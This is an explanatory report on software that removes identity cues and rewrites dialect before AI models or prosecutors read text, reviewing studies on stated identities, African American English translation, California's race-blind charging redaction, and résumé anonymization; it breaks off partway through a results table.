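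The results may also reflect chance, because they come from a single run with one random seed. With no identity in the prompt, Llama 3.3 scored 51.0% on MMLU-Pro in the preprint and 50.1% in the final paper. That 0.9-point difference, whatever its cause, is larger than the model's PB of 0.350 on the same benchmark.

Any added sentence can change some answers, whether or not it mentions an identity. A good control would replace the 18 identities with 18 irrelevant remarks, such as "I own a blue bicycle", and calculate PB for those. None of the baselines does this, so it is unclear how much of the smaller gaps comes from identity rather than the model's general sensitivity to wording.

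Stated identities can have larger effects than these. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, adding user biographies made Claude Opus refuse some users about three times as often as in the control. These biographies would also be a harder test for the framework, because they convey the user's identity through several details, some of which do not fit a preset category.

### Why removal equalizes the answers

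Identical text gives every user the same distribution of answers, so the fall in PB mainly measures how often the rewriter turned all 18 versions of a question into the same text. It reveals little about the models, and the same rewriter should work about as well with any other model that reacts to stated identity. The task was also fairly easy because the main experiment used a fixed sentence and categories that the recognizer was set up to find.

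Removing a stated identity only works if the rewritten message replaces the original. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender and compared each answer with the one the model gave when the text mentioned neither. These decisions concern fairness to the person described rather than to the user, but the technical problem is the same.

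Telling the models to ignore race and gender partly reduced the differences between groups, but it moved their answers further from those they gave without that information. For GPT-4.1, the average distance between the two sets of answers rose from 3.85 to 4.64 on a log-odds scale, where zero means identical answers. When the researchers asked it to estimate what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, the distance was 9.24.

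Christian and Mazor then added a redacted version of the text to the same conversation and told the model to use only that version. The distance was still 7.25. Only a fresh copy of the model, which had never seen the original, was free of the influence of race and gender, and the setup guaranteed this result. Middleware that adds a cleaned message but leaves the original in the conversation history would probably fail in the same way.

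The models left some identity cues in when they wrote the redacted prompts themselves. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of its prompts, depending on the instruction. Qwen2.5 7B left them in 65% to 78%.

### Whether the rewritten questions keep their meaning

To check that the framework preserved answer quality, Zhang and colleagues compared its results with Llama 3.3's results on questions that never contained a user identity. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was 80.5% after rewriting and 80.3% without an identity. Scores were also nearly the same on AmbigQA (26.0 and 25.7 out of 100) and Do-Not-Answer (94.1% and 93.9%).

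Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 50.1% to 49.1% after rewriting. The difference may be due to chance, as the preprint shows a loss of only 0.2 points. If it is real, rewriting lowered accuracy for the average user on this benchmark by more than the 0.350 points by which accuracy for each identity typically differed from the mean.

Two of the paper's authors also checked 500 rewritten TruthfulQA questions by hand. A rewrite passed if it kept all the essential information and removed the irrelevant identities, and all but six (98.8%) passed. At that failure rate, the framework would mishandle about nine of the 790 questions for each identity. Only some of those mistakes would change the answer, which fits the remaining PB of about one question.

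The rewriter failed in two ways. It deleted essential terms, as in the question about a woman with short hair, so the user would get an answer to a different question. It also kept irrelevant ones. When a user said "I am a full-time worker" and asked whether Americans have been working more hours over time, the rewriter kept the mention of the user's job, probably because it shares a topic with the question. The assistant would still answer the right question, but its answer may differ from the one an unemployed user would get.

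The pass rate is high partly because the researchers attached identities to existing questions that do not depend on who is asking. A program that always deleted the attached sentence would have passed most of the time. The check is much weaker evidence about performance on messages like the one about a chemist's salary, where the user's own identity affects the answer.

### A stricter test of relevance

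In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tested which personal details a model needs. They used 533 messages that contained details such as names, places, dates and occupations. For each message, they deleted details, made them vaguer or kept them, searching for the version that revealed the least and still led to an acceptable answer.

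The largest models needed few of the details. In open-ended requests, GPT-5 still gave acceptable answers after the search had deleted 85.7% of the details and made another 8.6% vaguer. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, needed 69.7% of the details in their original form. So whether a detail is necessary depends partly on the model that answers, but the relevance check in Identity-Robust Generation is based only on the question.

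Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li then asked models to predict, without any search, which details to delete. The models usually left in more information than GPT-5 needed. They tended to make details vaguer when they could have deleted them, even though the researchers had explained in the instructions that deletion protects privacy better.

This result is hard to compare with the much better pass rate of 98.8% because the tasks differ. The open-ended messages came from real users and contained at least three types of personal information, though most of these details were not social groups. A prediction counted as successful only if it was at least as protective as the best version the search had found. Still, the results suggest that relevance checks will make more mistakes on ordinary messages than on benchmark questions with one added sentence, and that many of those mistakes will leave identity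 cues in place.

### Stable knowledge and changing answers

A stated identity could lower accuracy by distorting the model's internal representation of the facts, or by changing which answer the model gives while leaving that representation intact. Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence of each in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes to tell true answers from false ones using the model's attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the text.

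Probes on the ten best attention heads distinguished true from false answers with an average accuracy of 86% to 87% for every identity. The accuracy of the model's own answers on TruthfulQA varied more, by up to 3.8% between identities. Relative to the mean, the standard deviation was 0.33% for the probes and 1.12% for the answers. The researchers conclude that identity affects how the model generates an answer, not the knowledge stored in it.

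The result shows that information about which answer is true remains available when an identity is present. It does not show that the model's knowledge is entirely unaffected, because averaging the ten best heads could hide changes elsewhere. A probe also detects information whether or not the model uses it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested directly whether a language model uses internal information when it predicts the opinions of demographic groups, by transferring internal activity between prompts about different groups. Transferring the activity of one attention head had no significant effect on the predictions. Transferring the activity of 32 heads in the same layer had a significant effect for groups defined by age and political party, but not for groups defined by religion and party.

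Middleware does not depend on whether identity distorts the model's internal facts, because it removes identity before the model reads the message. The probe result matters more for methods that change the model, since it suggests that developers would not have to teach the model the facts again for each group of users.

### Cost and use in practice

The first two stages require running the recognizer and calling a language model at least once before the assistant can start its answer. Christian and Mazor note that their method, which queries a second copy of the model, also increases computation and delay.

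Timings for a related task suggest that the choice of model greatly affects speed. To guide their search, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li needed a model to pick the more private of two versions of a message. OpenAI's o1, o3 and o3-mini took between 4.3 and 8.1 seconds per comparison, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task took 0.31 seconds and agreed with human judgments about as often. A small model trained to check relevance might bring a similar speedup.

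No major assistant is known to remove identity cues from users' messages before answering them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement as parts of the system around its models. It also mentions other, unspecified layers, which could include removing identity cues. Custom instructions and memory, however, give the model more information about the user.

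ChatGPT also deliberately uses one kind of identity, the user's age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the service estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It considers the user's stated age, how old the account is, when the user is active and how usage changes over time. If the user seems to be a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. A provider could apply age limits to the account and still use middleware to remove a stated age from questions that do not depend on it.

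Privacy filters are the closest widely available tools, but they serve a different purpose. OpenAI's free Privacy Filter model finds and masks personal information in text. It was released on April 22, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The model covers eight types of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI recommends it for preparing training data and for indexing, logging and reviewing text, and says it uses a version of the model in its own privacy work.

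Such a filter hides which individual a text is about, while identity-blind middleware hides the user's social group. "I am a Muslim woman" contains none of the eight types, so the filter should leave it in place. It would mask a name, which can also signal a group, but without checking whether the answer depends on it. The filter takes little compute because it labels the whole text in a single pass and uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters at a time. OpenAI says developers can fine-tune it for their own policies, so they could train it to recognize social groups and use it in place of the framework's recognizer. The relevance check would still need a separate model.

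## Rewriting dialect and style into standard English

Unlike a stated identity, a dialect affects the grammar, spelling and vocabulary of a whole message, so middleware has to translate all of it into Standard American English. The model that does this may misread the dialect, and the assistant cannot detect the mistake because it sees only the translation.

### How one verb can change a health question

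AAE grammar marks some distinctions differently from SAE. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) describes two features involving the verb "to be". Habitual "be" marks a repeated action, so "he be walking to school" means he regularly walks there. Copula deletion leaves the verb out, so "she fun" means she is fun.

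A user who writes "My chest be hurting. What should I do?" has a pain that keeps coming back, while a user who writes "My chest hurting. What should I do?" is in pain now. Faithful translations would be "My chest often hurts" and "My chest is hurting".

A translator that treats "be" as a mistake for "is" would turn both "My chest be hurting" and "My chest hurting" into "My chest is hurting". The assistant might then tell someone who used "be" to describe a recurring pain to call an ambulance, when it should have asked how often the pain comes and what brings it on. The reverse mistake, turning "My chest hurting" into "My chest often hurts", is more dangerous because the assistant may suggest an appointment to someone who needs emergency care.

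Rewriting a user's style can also change the meaning of a message. A rewriter that makes hedged requests more direct could turn "I think I took my pill twice" into "I took my pill twice". In a request for an email, "I think" may only be polite, but here it means the user is unsure whether they took a second dose. Non-native English can also be ambiguous. "I take this pill two days" could mean for two days or two days a week, and a rewriter that corrects the grammar has to pick one.

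### How well models understand AAE

Models seem to handle habitual "be" better than many other features of AAE. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, 2023) had GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's Flan-T5 translate between AAE and SAE. The 346 AAE texts came from social media, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus groups, and AAE speakers wrote an SAE version of each for comparison.

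AAE speakers also rated a sample of the translations. They generally found translations into SAE more human-like than those into AAE, but less faithful to the original's meaning and tone. The models also tended to remove offensive words, especially when translating into SAE, but this doesn't fully explain the loss of meaning, which also occurred in texts without such words.

The models mostly interpreted habitual "be", "ain't" and double negatives correctly. They had more trouble with words that look like SAE but mean something else:

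- "It used to be broken controllers" means that there used to be broken controllers. GPT-4 wrote "It used to be that controllers would break".
- One speaker had been wild "since a juvi", which the human translator took to mean since being a juvenile. ChatGPT's version said the speaker had behaved recklessly since a time in juvenile detention.
- "He faded" meant that he was high, but Flan-T5 left the phrase unchanged. In a question about drug interactions, this could be the most important fact.

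De Timmerman and colleagues tested how well two newer models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, detect five grammatical features in 100 excerpts from recorded conversations with AAE speakers. The models found habitual "be" in every excerpt that contained it, but they often reported features that were not there. Averaged over the five features, 49% of Gemini's detections were correct without reasoning and 74% with it. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figure was 51%.

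When the models correctly detected a feature, they were less accurate at pointing to the right words if the feature was a missing word, as in copula deletion. In the chest pain example, the message without "be" may therefore be the harder one to translate. This evidence is indirect because detecting a feature on request is a different task from translating it. The reference labels also came from a single linguist, and none of the annotators spoke AAE.

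*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to translate a much larger set of 17,495 tweets from accounts associated with AAE. Only 16 translations failed outright. The translator's safety filter blocked ten of the tweets, mainly for violent insults or sexual content involving minors. In middleware, such a block would stop the message before the assistant could decide how to respond.

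Three native AAE speakers then reviewed 2,000 examples. The paper's 91.3% figure for semantic equivalence is how often all three gave the same verdict, not the share of translations they judged faithful.

It is less certain that the translations preserved tone. An automatic classifier labelled each tweet and its translation as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 18.6% of the pairs. Positive labels rose from 3,392 for the AAE tweets to 4,440 for the translations. Either the translator made some tweets sound more cheerful or the classifier misread the AAE as less positive than it was. If the translator was responsible, similar middleware could make a user's distress look milder than it is. The researchers also object that translation erases the dialect, and they adjust the model's internal activity instead.

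### A translator that also checks the answer

One way to catch translation errors is to keep the original question and compare the answer with it. Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, built such a system for questions like "Will my data be sold to advertisers?" It uses two agents, which are language models with different instructions:

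1. The dialect agent receives a short description of the user's dialect and translates the question into SAE.
2. The privacy agent receives the translation and a passage from the privacy policy. It answers the question and explains its reasoning.
3. The dialect agent compares the answer with the original question. If it finds no misunderstanding, the system returns the answer.
4. If the dialect agent disagrees, it explains why and the privacy agent reconsiders. This loop runs at most twice.

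The researchers tested the system on two sets of questions about privacy policies. In PrivacyQA, the model decides whether a passage from a policy is relevant to the question, and in PolicyQA, it extracts a short answer from the policy. Software called Multi-VALUE applied grammatical rules to convert the questions from Standard American English (SAE) into 50 other dialects.

The main results cover SAE and the five dialects with the lowest average scores before the intervention: rural AAE, Jamaican, Aboriginal, Welsh and Southwest England English. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that penalizes both wrong and missed answers. Each cell shows the score with plain prompting, then with the two agents, without worked examples in the prompt.

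| Test | Model | SAE | Rural AAE | Largest gap between any two dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyQA | GPT-4o mini | 39.4 → 60.1 | 34.4 → 58.8 | 9.3 → 2.5 |
| PrivacyQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 → 54.9 | 34.9 → 52.7 | 14.4 → 2.9 |
| PrivacyQA | DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 53.2 → 58.2 | 51.0 → 57.9 | 3.7 → 1.7 |
| PolicyQA | GPT-4o mini | 35.2 → 46.4 | 34.3 → 44.4 | 2.9 → 2.0 |
| PolicyQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 → 38.1 | 26.0 → 37.4 | 7.9 → 2.3 |
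| PolicyQA | DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 45.5 → 45.1 | 43.6 → 48.0 | 3.3 → 3.2 |

The largest gap shrank in every row, but AAE speakers did not always benefit relative to SAE speakers. On PolicyQA, GPT-4o mini's gap between SAE and rural AAE grew from 0.9 to 2.0 points. DeepSeek-R1's largest gap on the same test barely changed, because rural AAE and other dialects overtook SAE.

The choice of dialects probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is. Some of the five dialects will have scored low partly by chance, and their scores would tend to rise in a second test even without the agents.

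Much of the gain is also unrelated to dialect. GPT-4o mini's score on PrivacyQA rose by 20.7 points for questions that were already in SAE, so translation cannot be the cause. Adding eight worked examples to the plain prompt, without translation, raised its SAE score to 60.5 and reduced the largest gap from 9.3 to 5.8 points. When both setups had worked examples, the agents still narrowed the largest gap in five of the six comparisons. The exception was DeepSeek-R1 on PrivacyQA, where the gap grew from 6.4 to 7.3 points.

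Klisura and colleagues' full results for GPT-4o mini on PrivacyQA show the effects of translation and checking separately. With plain prompting, the model scored 39.4 in SAE and 34.8 in AAE (the general variety, not the rural one in the table). The privacy agent's first answers, based on the translated questions, scored 53.2 and 52.9, which nearly closed the gap. After the check, the AAE score rose to 57.0 and the SAE score to 60.1 or 61.0, depending on which of the paper's tables is correct. The check therefore improved accuracy for both groups but reopened a gap of three to four points.

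The check can also introduce errors. Across dialects, the dialect agent overrode about 23% of the privacy agent's initial answers on PrivacyQA. Of these overrides, 63.4% corrected a mistake and 24.1% replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Checking also means the system may not be identity-blind. The privacy agent at first sees only the SAE translation, but an objection from the dialect agent can quote the original wording or discuss the dialect. After that, two users who asked the same question may get different distributions of answers. A safer design would use the objection to correct the translation, then send only the new translation to a fresh copy of the privacy agent.

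The system also needs to know which dialect the user speaks, so middleware would have to ask the user or guess. This information had little effect on the final answers. When the researchers told the dialect agent only that it was an expert in English dialects, the average score on PrivacyQA fell from 59.7 to 58.9.

### Asking the model to rephrase the question first

Lin and colleagues tried a simpler approach on ReDial, their set of reasoning questions in SAE and AAE. They told models to rephrase each question in standard English and then answer it. This generally improved scores on both versions, but the models still did worse on AAE questions with rephrasing than on SAE questions without it. Rephrasing also made the responses longer, so AAE speakers would pay more for worse service.

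One likely reason for the remaining gap is that the same model translated and answered each question. If a model misinterprets a phrase such as "half as much as he be runnin'", its translation may repeat the error. The original question also stays in the conversation, where it can still influence the answer. A difference in subject matter cannot explain the gap, because both versions of a ReDial question have the same meaning.

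Middleware could avoid both problems by using a different model to translate and hiding the original message from the assistant. The ReDial result is therefore evidence against a simpler substitute for middleware, but not against middleware itself.

### Translating health questions before a search

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, and dialect can affect which documents they find. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested six retrievers, the programs that rank documents by how well they match a query, in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*. Five convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and look for similar lists. The sixth, BM25, matches words.

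The documents were 112,165 replies by doctors on a website where people ask health questions. For each question, the retriever had to find the reply the doctor had originally written. The measure was reciprocal rank, 1/r, where r is the position of the correct reply in the retriever's list, so a correct reply scored 1 in first place and 0.1 in tenth. Other replies counted as wrong even if they would have helped the user.

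In a controlled test, the researchers used software to add features of AAE to 4,999 questions in SAE, making three versions of each. All six retrievers ranked the correct reply lower for the AAE versions. The researchers then compared 647 real questions that a classifier had identified as AAE with 659 real questions in SAE. Every retriever's average score was again lower for AAE, though BGE-large's gap was not statistically significant.

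To test a possible remedy, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini translate the 647 AAE questions into SAE, then repeated the search. The last column below is the original gap minus the improvement.

| Retriever | Gap with software-made AAE | Gap with real questions | Change after translation | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | +0.032 | 0.002 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | +0.044 | 0.047 |
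| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | +0.023 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 | 0.082 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 | 0.066 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

Translation improved the results of BGE-large, Llama-Nemotron and BM25. It made no significant difference to the other three, and it did not fully close any of the five significant gaps.

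Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the content of the questions, which a faithful translation preserves. The words that most distinguished the real AAE questions from the SAE ones included "she", "her", "periods" and "baby", which point to different patients and health problems rather than to dialect. If a website has many similar replies about pregnancy, finding the right one is hard in any dialect. The AAE questions were also shorter, with a median of 309 characters compared with 358, so they may have given the retriever less information.

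The translator may also have lost or added medical content, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. These mistakes could hide a benefit by harming some searches while better wording helped others. Some of the people who wrote the questions may not speak AAE, because the classifier judged only the text, and features such as missing verb endings also occur in non-native English.

Three retrievers did not improve, which suggests that dialect itself does little to hurt their performance on real questions, provided the translations are accurate. Comparing AAE and SAE questions on the same topics and of similar length would show how much of the gap is due to dialect.

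Middleware would also have to translate the message before the assistant runs a search, at least for retrievers that benefit from translation. If the assistant searches with the user's original message and the middleware rewrites only what the answering model receives, the dialect will still affect the search results.

### Synthetic and human-written dialect

Researchers often use software to convert Standard American English into African American English (AAE) to get two versions of the same question. The results can overstate or understate how much dialect affects a model's answers. On the ReDial benchmark, AAE generated with fixed rules understated the effect.

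The synthetic dialect in the retrieval study may have overstated the effect of dialect on retrieval. Tang and colleagues found recognizable AAE in the altered questions, but also errors that no dialect explains. One question that began "I have a problem with my gum" became "She have a problem with for me gum". Such a sentence could worsen retrieval because it is garbled and seems to be about someone else. For the three retrievers that translation didn't help, the gaps with synthetic AAE were 0.023 to 0.040, whereas translating real AAE changed their scores by at most 0.005.

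Language models produce more fluent AAE than rule-based methods do, but they use its features at different rates from human speakers. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model-written AAE with human tweets. GPT-4o used habitual "be" about twice as often as the human writers, while Llama used it about a tenth as often. Testing a translator on Llama's AAE would therefore rarely show whether it handles habitual "be" correctly, which is the feature that matters in the chest pain example.

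Human review can remove some of these errors. Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5 nano translate their questions into AAE as literally as possible. They built all 14,440 dialect prompts from 546 translated parts, so they could review every part and correct any errors before running any model on the prompts. This protects the meaning of the questions, but a literal translation leaves out phrases and conversational habits that an AAE speaker might use.

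Synthetic dialect is especially problematic for testing translators. Klisura and colleagues generated their dialect questions with Multi-VALUE, which applies fixed rules to SAE, so the dialect agent mainly had to undo those rules. The researchers checked more than 500 translations and found no invented content, but some of the inputs are unlike anything a person would write. For example, the agent translated "It is access to my information?" as "Who is going to have access to my information?" It had to guess the "who", and a real user's message would have no SAE original to recover. The small gaps that remained in this test may therefore be larger for people who write in AAE.

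## What the cleaned text still reveals

Even a perfect translation into Standard American English can leave clues to who wrote a message, such as its topic or the name of a neighborhood. Software that removes identity cues therefore needs three tests. A coverage test checks whether the software removed every cue it targets. A prediction test measures residual leakage, which is how well someone can infer identity from the remaining text. An outcome test checks whether answers or decisions change.

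Software that passes one test can fail another. It might delete every name in a police report but leave a street address that suggests the suspect's race. It might also hide race completely without changing any decisions, if race had no influence on them.

In one large real-world case, prosecutors' offices in California use language models to remove race from police reports before a prosecutor decides whether to charge someone. A person rather than an AI assistant reads the cleaned text, but the redaction task is much the same.

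### California's race-blind charging law

Since January 2025, California law has required prosecutors to make a first decision on most cases without knowing the race of the people involved. The City of San Diego's *Penal Code 741 and Race-Blind Charging by Prosecutors* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The office redacts the race of every suspect, victim and witness, including words that suggest it.
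2. A prosecutor reads the redacted report and decides whether to charge the case.
3. The same prosecutor reviews the unredacted report and all other evidence, then decides again.
4. If the second decision reverses the first, the prosecutor documents the change.

According to the statute's text, as published by Counsel Stack, the prosecutor who makes the first decision must not already know the redacted facts. That decision is only whether to charge the case, not which charges to bring.

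In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated bc2, an open-source program they developed to do the redaction. bc2 first extracts the text of a police report, which may be a scan. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then finds the narrative, where officers describe what happened, and a second call to the same model replaces identity cues with placeholders. For example, "Maria Lopez saw a Black man on Oak Street" might become "Victim 1 saw a Race 1 man on Street 1".

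Finally, bc2 compares the result with the original. If more than about 10% of the characters outside the placeholders have changed, it rejects the result and tries again. A dialect translator can't use this check because it has to change the text outside the placeholders.

The state requires offices to redact people's names, descriptions of skin color, and explicit mentions of race or ethnicity. bc2 also removes hair color, hairstyle, eye color, and precise locations, such as addresses, neighborhoods, and shops.

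Of California's 58 county prosecutors' offices, 29 told Walia and colleagues that they used bc2. Seventeen offices supplied figures for 2025. They referred 164,058 cases to race-blind review that year and completed the review in 119,030. Los Angeles County accounted for about half of the completed reviews but didn't explain why it left others incomplete. In the other offices, the most common reason for not completing a review was that the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information, which happened about 3,700 times. Redaction doesn't help when the reader already knows the hidden information, and that includes an AI assistant with a stored profile of the user.

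### Whether the targeted cues are gone

To test coverage, Walia and colleagues ran several redaction tools on 1,067 police narratives from 88 jurisdictions. GPT-5.5 searched the results for leftover cues, and the researchers corrected its counts using a small sample that a person had also checked. These are the results for people's names, the one category that all the tools target:

| Tool | Narratives with at least one name left |
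|---|---|
| No redaction | 97.8% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% |
| bc2, current version | 2.1% |

This measure is strict because a narrative fails if even one name is missed. Suppose a tool catches 98% of names and a narrative contains 50 of them. If the misses are independent, the tool has a 36% chance of catching all 50. Privacy Filter's result therefore doesn't mean it misses two-thirds of names. The strict measure still suits middleware, since one leftover name is enough to make two users' messages differ.

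The comparison favors bc2 because the researchers improved its prompts by studying its errors on the same narratives. The first version, which sometimes missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a White woman, left at least one targeted cue in 30.0% of narratives. The current version leaves at least one in 6.7%, or 3.3% counting only the legally required categories. Walia and colleagues acknowledge that these figures may be optimistic. The human check covered only 103 documents, 25 of them long enough for the main sample, so it can't establish a failure rate of 2% with much precision.

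Offices that used bc2 reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the cases it processed in 2025, but this figure is probably too low. It matches 1,138 reported failures divided by a total that includes Los Angeles County's 93,091 cases, even though Los Angeles did not report how many of its reviews failed for this reason. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. The Contra Costa and Monterey offices account for 86% of the reported failures. They may record failures more carefully than other offices, or their local police may write reports that are harder to redact.

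### Whether race can still be predicted

For the prediction test, Walia and colleagues used 1,445 reports that each described one arrested person and stated their race. xAI's Grok 4.3 read each narrative and scored how strongly its names, places, clothing, vehicles, speech and other details suggested that the person was not White. A statistical model then used these scores to predict whether the police had recorded the person as non-White. To simulate redaction, the researchers withheld the scores for details that a redactor would remove.

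They measured the accuracy of the predictions with the within-county AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that, given one White and one non-White person arrested in the same county, the model ranks the non-White person as more likely to be non-White. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The comparison stays within a county because prosecutors know where they work, so no redactor can hide the location from them. If people from different counties were compared, a model could score well just by learning how arrests in Mississippi differ from those in Idaho.

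| Information available to the model | Within-county AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| What remains after the required redactions | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| What remains after bc2's redactions | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| Baseline: alleged offenses, county demographics and basic features of the text | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

The redactions the state requires remove about 41% of the signal above the baseline, so an office can comply fully and still leave more than half of that signal. bc2's additional redactions remove 43.1% of the remainder, which leaves about a third of the original signal. Walia and colleagues suggest that California add locations and more physical descriptions to its requirements.

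These figures assume flawless redaction, so bc2's actual output may reveal somewhat more. But Grok scored the unredacted narratives, so an explicit mention of race could have influenced its scores for clothing or speech. That would exaggerate how much those details reveal by themselves.

Some identity clues are left in deliberately. Walia and colleagues argue that a victim's words in African American English should probably not be changed, because the prosecutor needs an unaltered account of the facts. Middleware that rewrites dialect would face the same problem whenever a user quotes someone else, for example to ask what a text message means.

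People can also pick up on the remaining clues. In *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021), an expert read reports redacted by an earlier program and estimated whether each case involved a Black person. The expert's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for a model given only the alleged offenses. The program had thus removed most of the clues that a reader could have used beyond the offense itself. These AUCs come from one county and a different task, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

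### Whether charging decisions change

In the same 2021 study, redaction did not substantially change how often prosecutors in a large district attorney's office charged people, either overall or within racial groups. However, there was little evidence of racial bias in the office's earlier decisions, so redaction had little to correct. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about what redaction would do in offices where race does affect charging.

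A larger randomized trial should provide better evidence. Its registration, *Blind Justice* by Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023), describes a plan to include about 49,000 cases from five offices. A computer would assign each case either to the usual procedure or to a race-blind review followed by a full one. The main question is whether race-blind review narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. The researchers also planned to check whether charging rates rise for everyone, since prosecutors might feel less empathy for a person without a name.

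In September 2026, Walia and colleagues wrote that the trial had recently ended but gave no results, so redaction's effect on charging remains unknown. The trial may also miss a small effect. The researchers calculated that it had an 81.3% chance of detecting a reduction in bias if the initial gap was 2.75 percentage points and redaction eliminated 90% of it.

A positive result would not carry over directly to AI assistants. Prosecutors in the race-blind group have to commit to an early decision and explain any later change, and either requirement could affect charging even without redaction. They also see the full file before making the final decision, whereas an assistant behind middleware never receives the original message.

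Redaction could make some outcomes less fair. *Justice without Sight?*, a critique of the California law, cites Hannah Shaffer's study of 336,000 court cases in North Carolina. Prosecutors who attributed racial disparities to bias had lower prison rates for Black defendants with criminal records than for similar White defendants. If such prosecutors use race to offset bias elsewhere in the system, hiding race would stop them. Walia and colleagues suggest that in a county where most arrested people belong to one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may assume that every redacted case involves that group and treat everyone more harshly.

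### Clues in anonymized résumés

Résumé screening is a closer parallel to middleware, because a language model reads the cleaned text. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding a section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. The added details, such as speaking Tamil, belonging to a robotics club or baking pastries, suggested a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, but the qualifications stayed the same.

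The models inferred ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997 and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980, where 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages listed on a résumé, but languages alone gave no indication of gender. Its score for gender rose from 0.474 with languages only to 0.774 once the résumé also listed activities, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. Several weak clues can add up to a strong one, so middleware that checks each detail separately might keep all of them because none seems to reveal much.

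Tan and colleagues also ran two outcome tests on 18 models. In one, a model chose between a résumé with the added details and the same résumé without them. In the other, it scored every résumé separately, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. Résumés suggesting Chinese men ranked highest overall in both tests. Those suggesting Indian candidates did worst in the direct comparisons, and those suggesting Malay women did worst in the scoring. The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points.

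Some of the details may have seemed relevant to the job. A robotics club can indicate technical interest, and an employer in Singapore might value Mandarin even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a particular language, and the ranking of the groups was similar in male- and female-dominated occupations. They deliberately chose stereotypical details, so their results show that models can respond to such clues, but not how much real applicants lose because of them.

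In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the clues were facts about the applicant. A language model can also add clues when it knows the applicant's name. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, each paired in turn with 40 names that suggested a German or Turkish man or woman. They removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles, then trained a simple classifier to guess from the remaining words the gender and ethnicity that the removed name had suggested.

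The classifier predicted gender with an AUC of 0.900 on résumés by GPT-4o mini, 0.915 on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.754 on those by Qwen3 8B. For ethnicity, the AUCs were 0.499, 0.540 and 0.503, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The most revealing word was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini more often used the gendered alternative "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau".

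The neutralizing step merged "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" into a single form, but it left "Fachkraft" as a separate word, so the contrast remained. Merging all three would remove this clue, though perhaps not others. It is safer to withhold the name before the model writes anything, as middleware does. Leininger and colleagues similarly suggest that people leave their names out when they ask a model for help with a résumé. Their study shows leakage but not discrimination, because they didn't test whether employers or screening software would treat these résumés differently.

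### How well rewriting hides the writer

Middleware that rewrites a whole message can remove subtler clues than middleware that deletes names. Barker and Kazakov (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Text Classification via Prompt-Based Text Transformation*, tested this on 10,000 Tripadvisor reviews of Disneyland parks. They removed named entities, such as the names of people and places, then had ChatGPT rewrite the reviews in four styles. For each version, they trained a new classifier to identify which of ten countries the reviewer came from. Always guessing the most common country would be right about 25% of the time.

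| Version of the reviews | Reviewer's country identified | Star rating predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5% | 56.3% |
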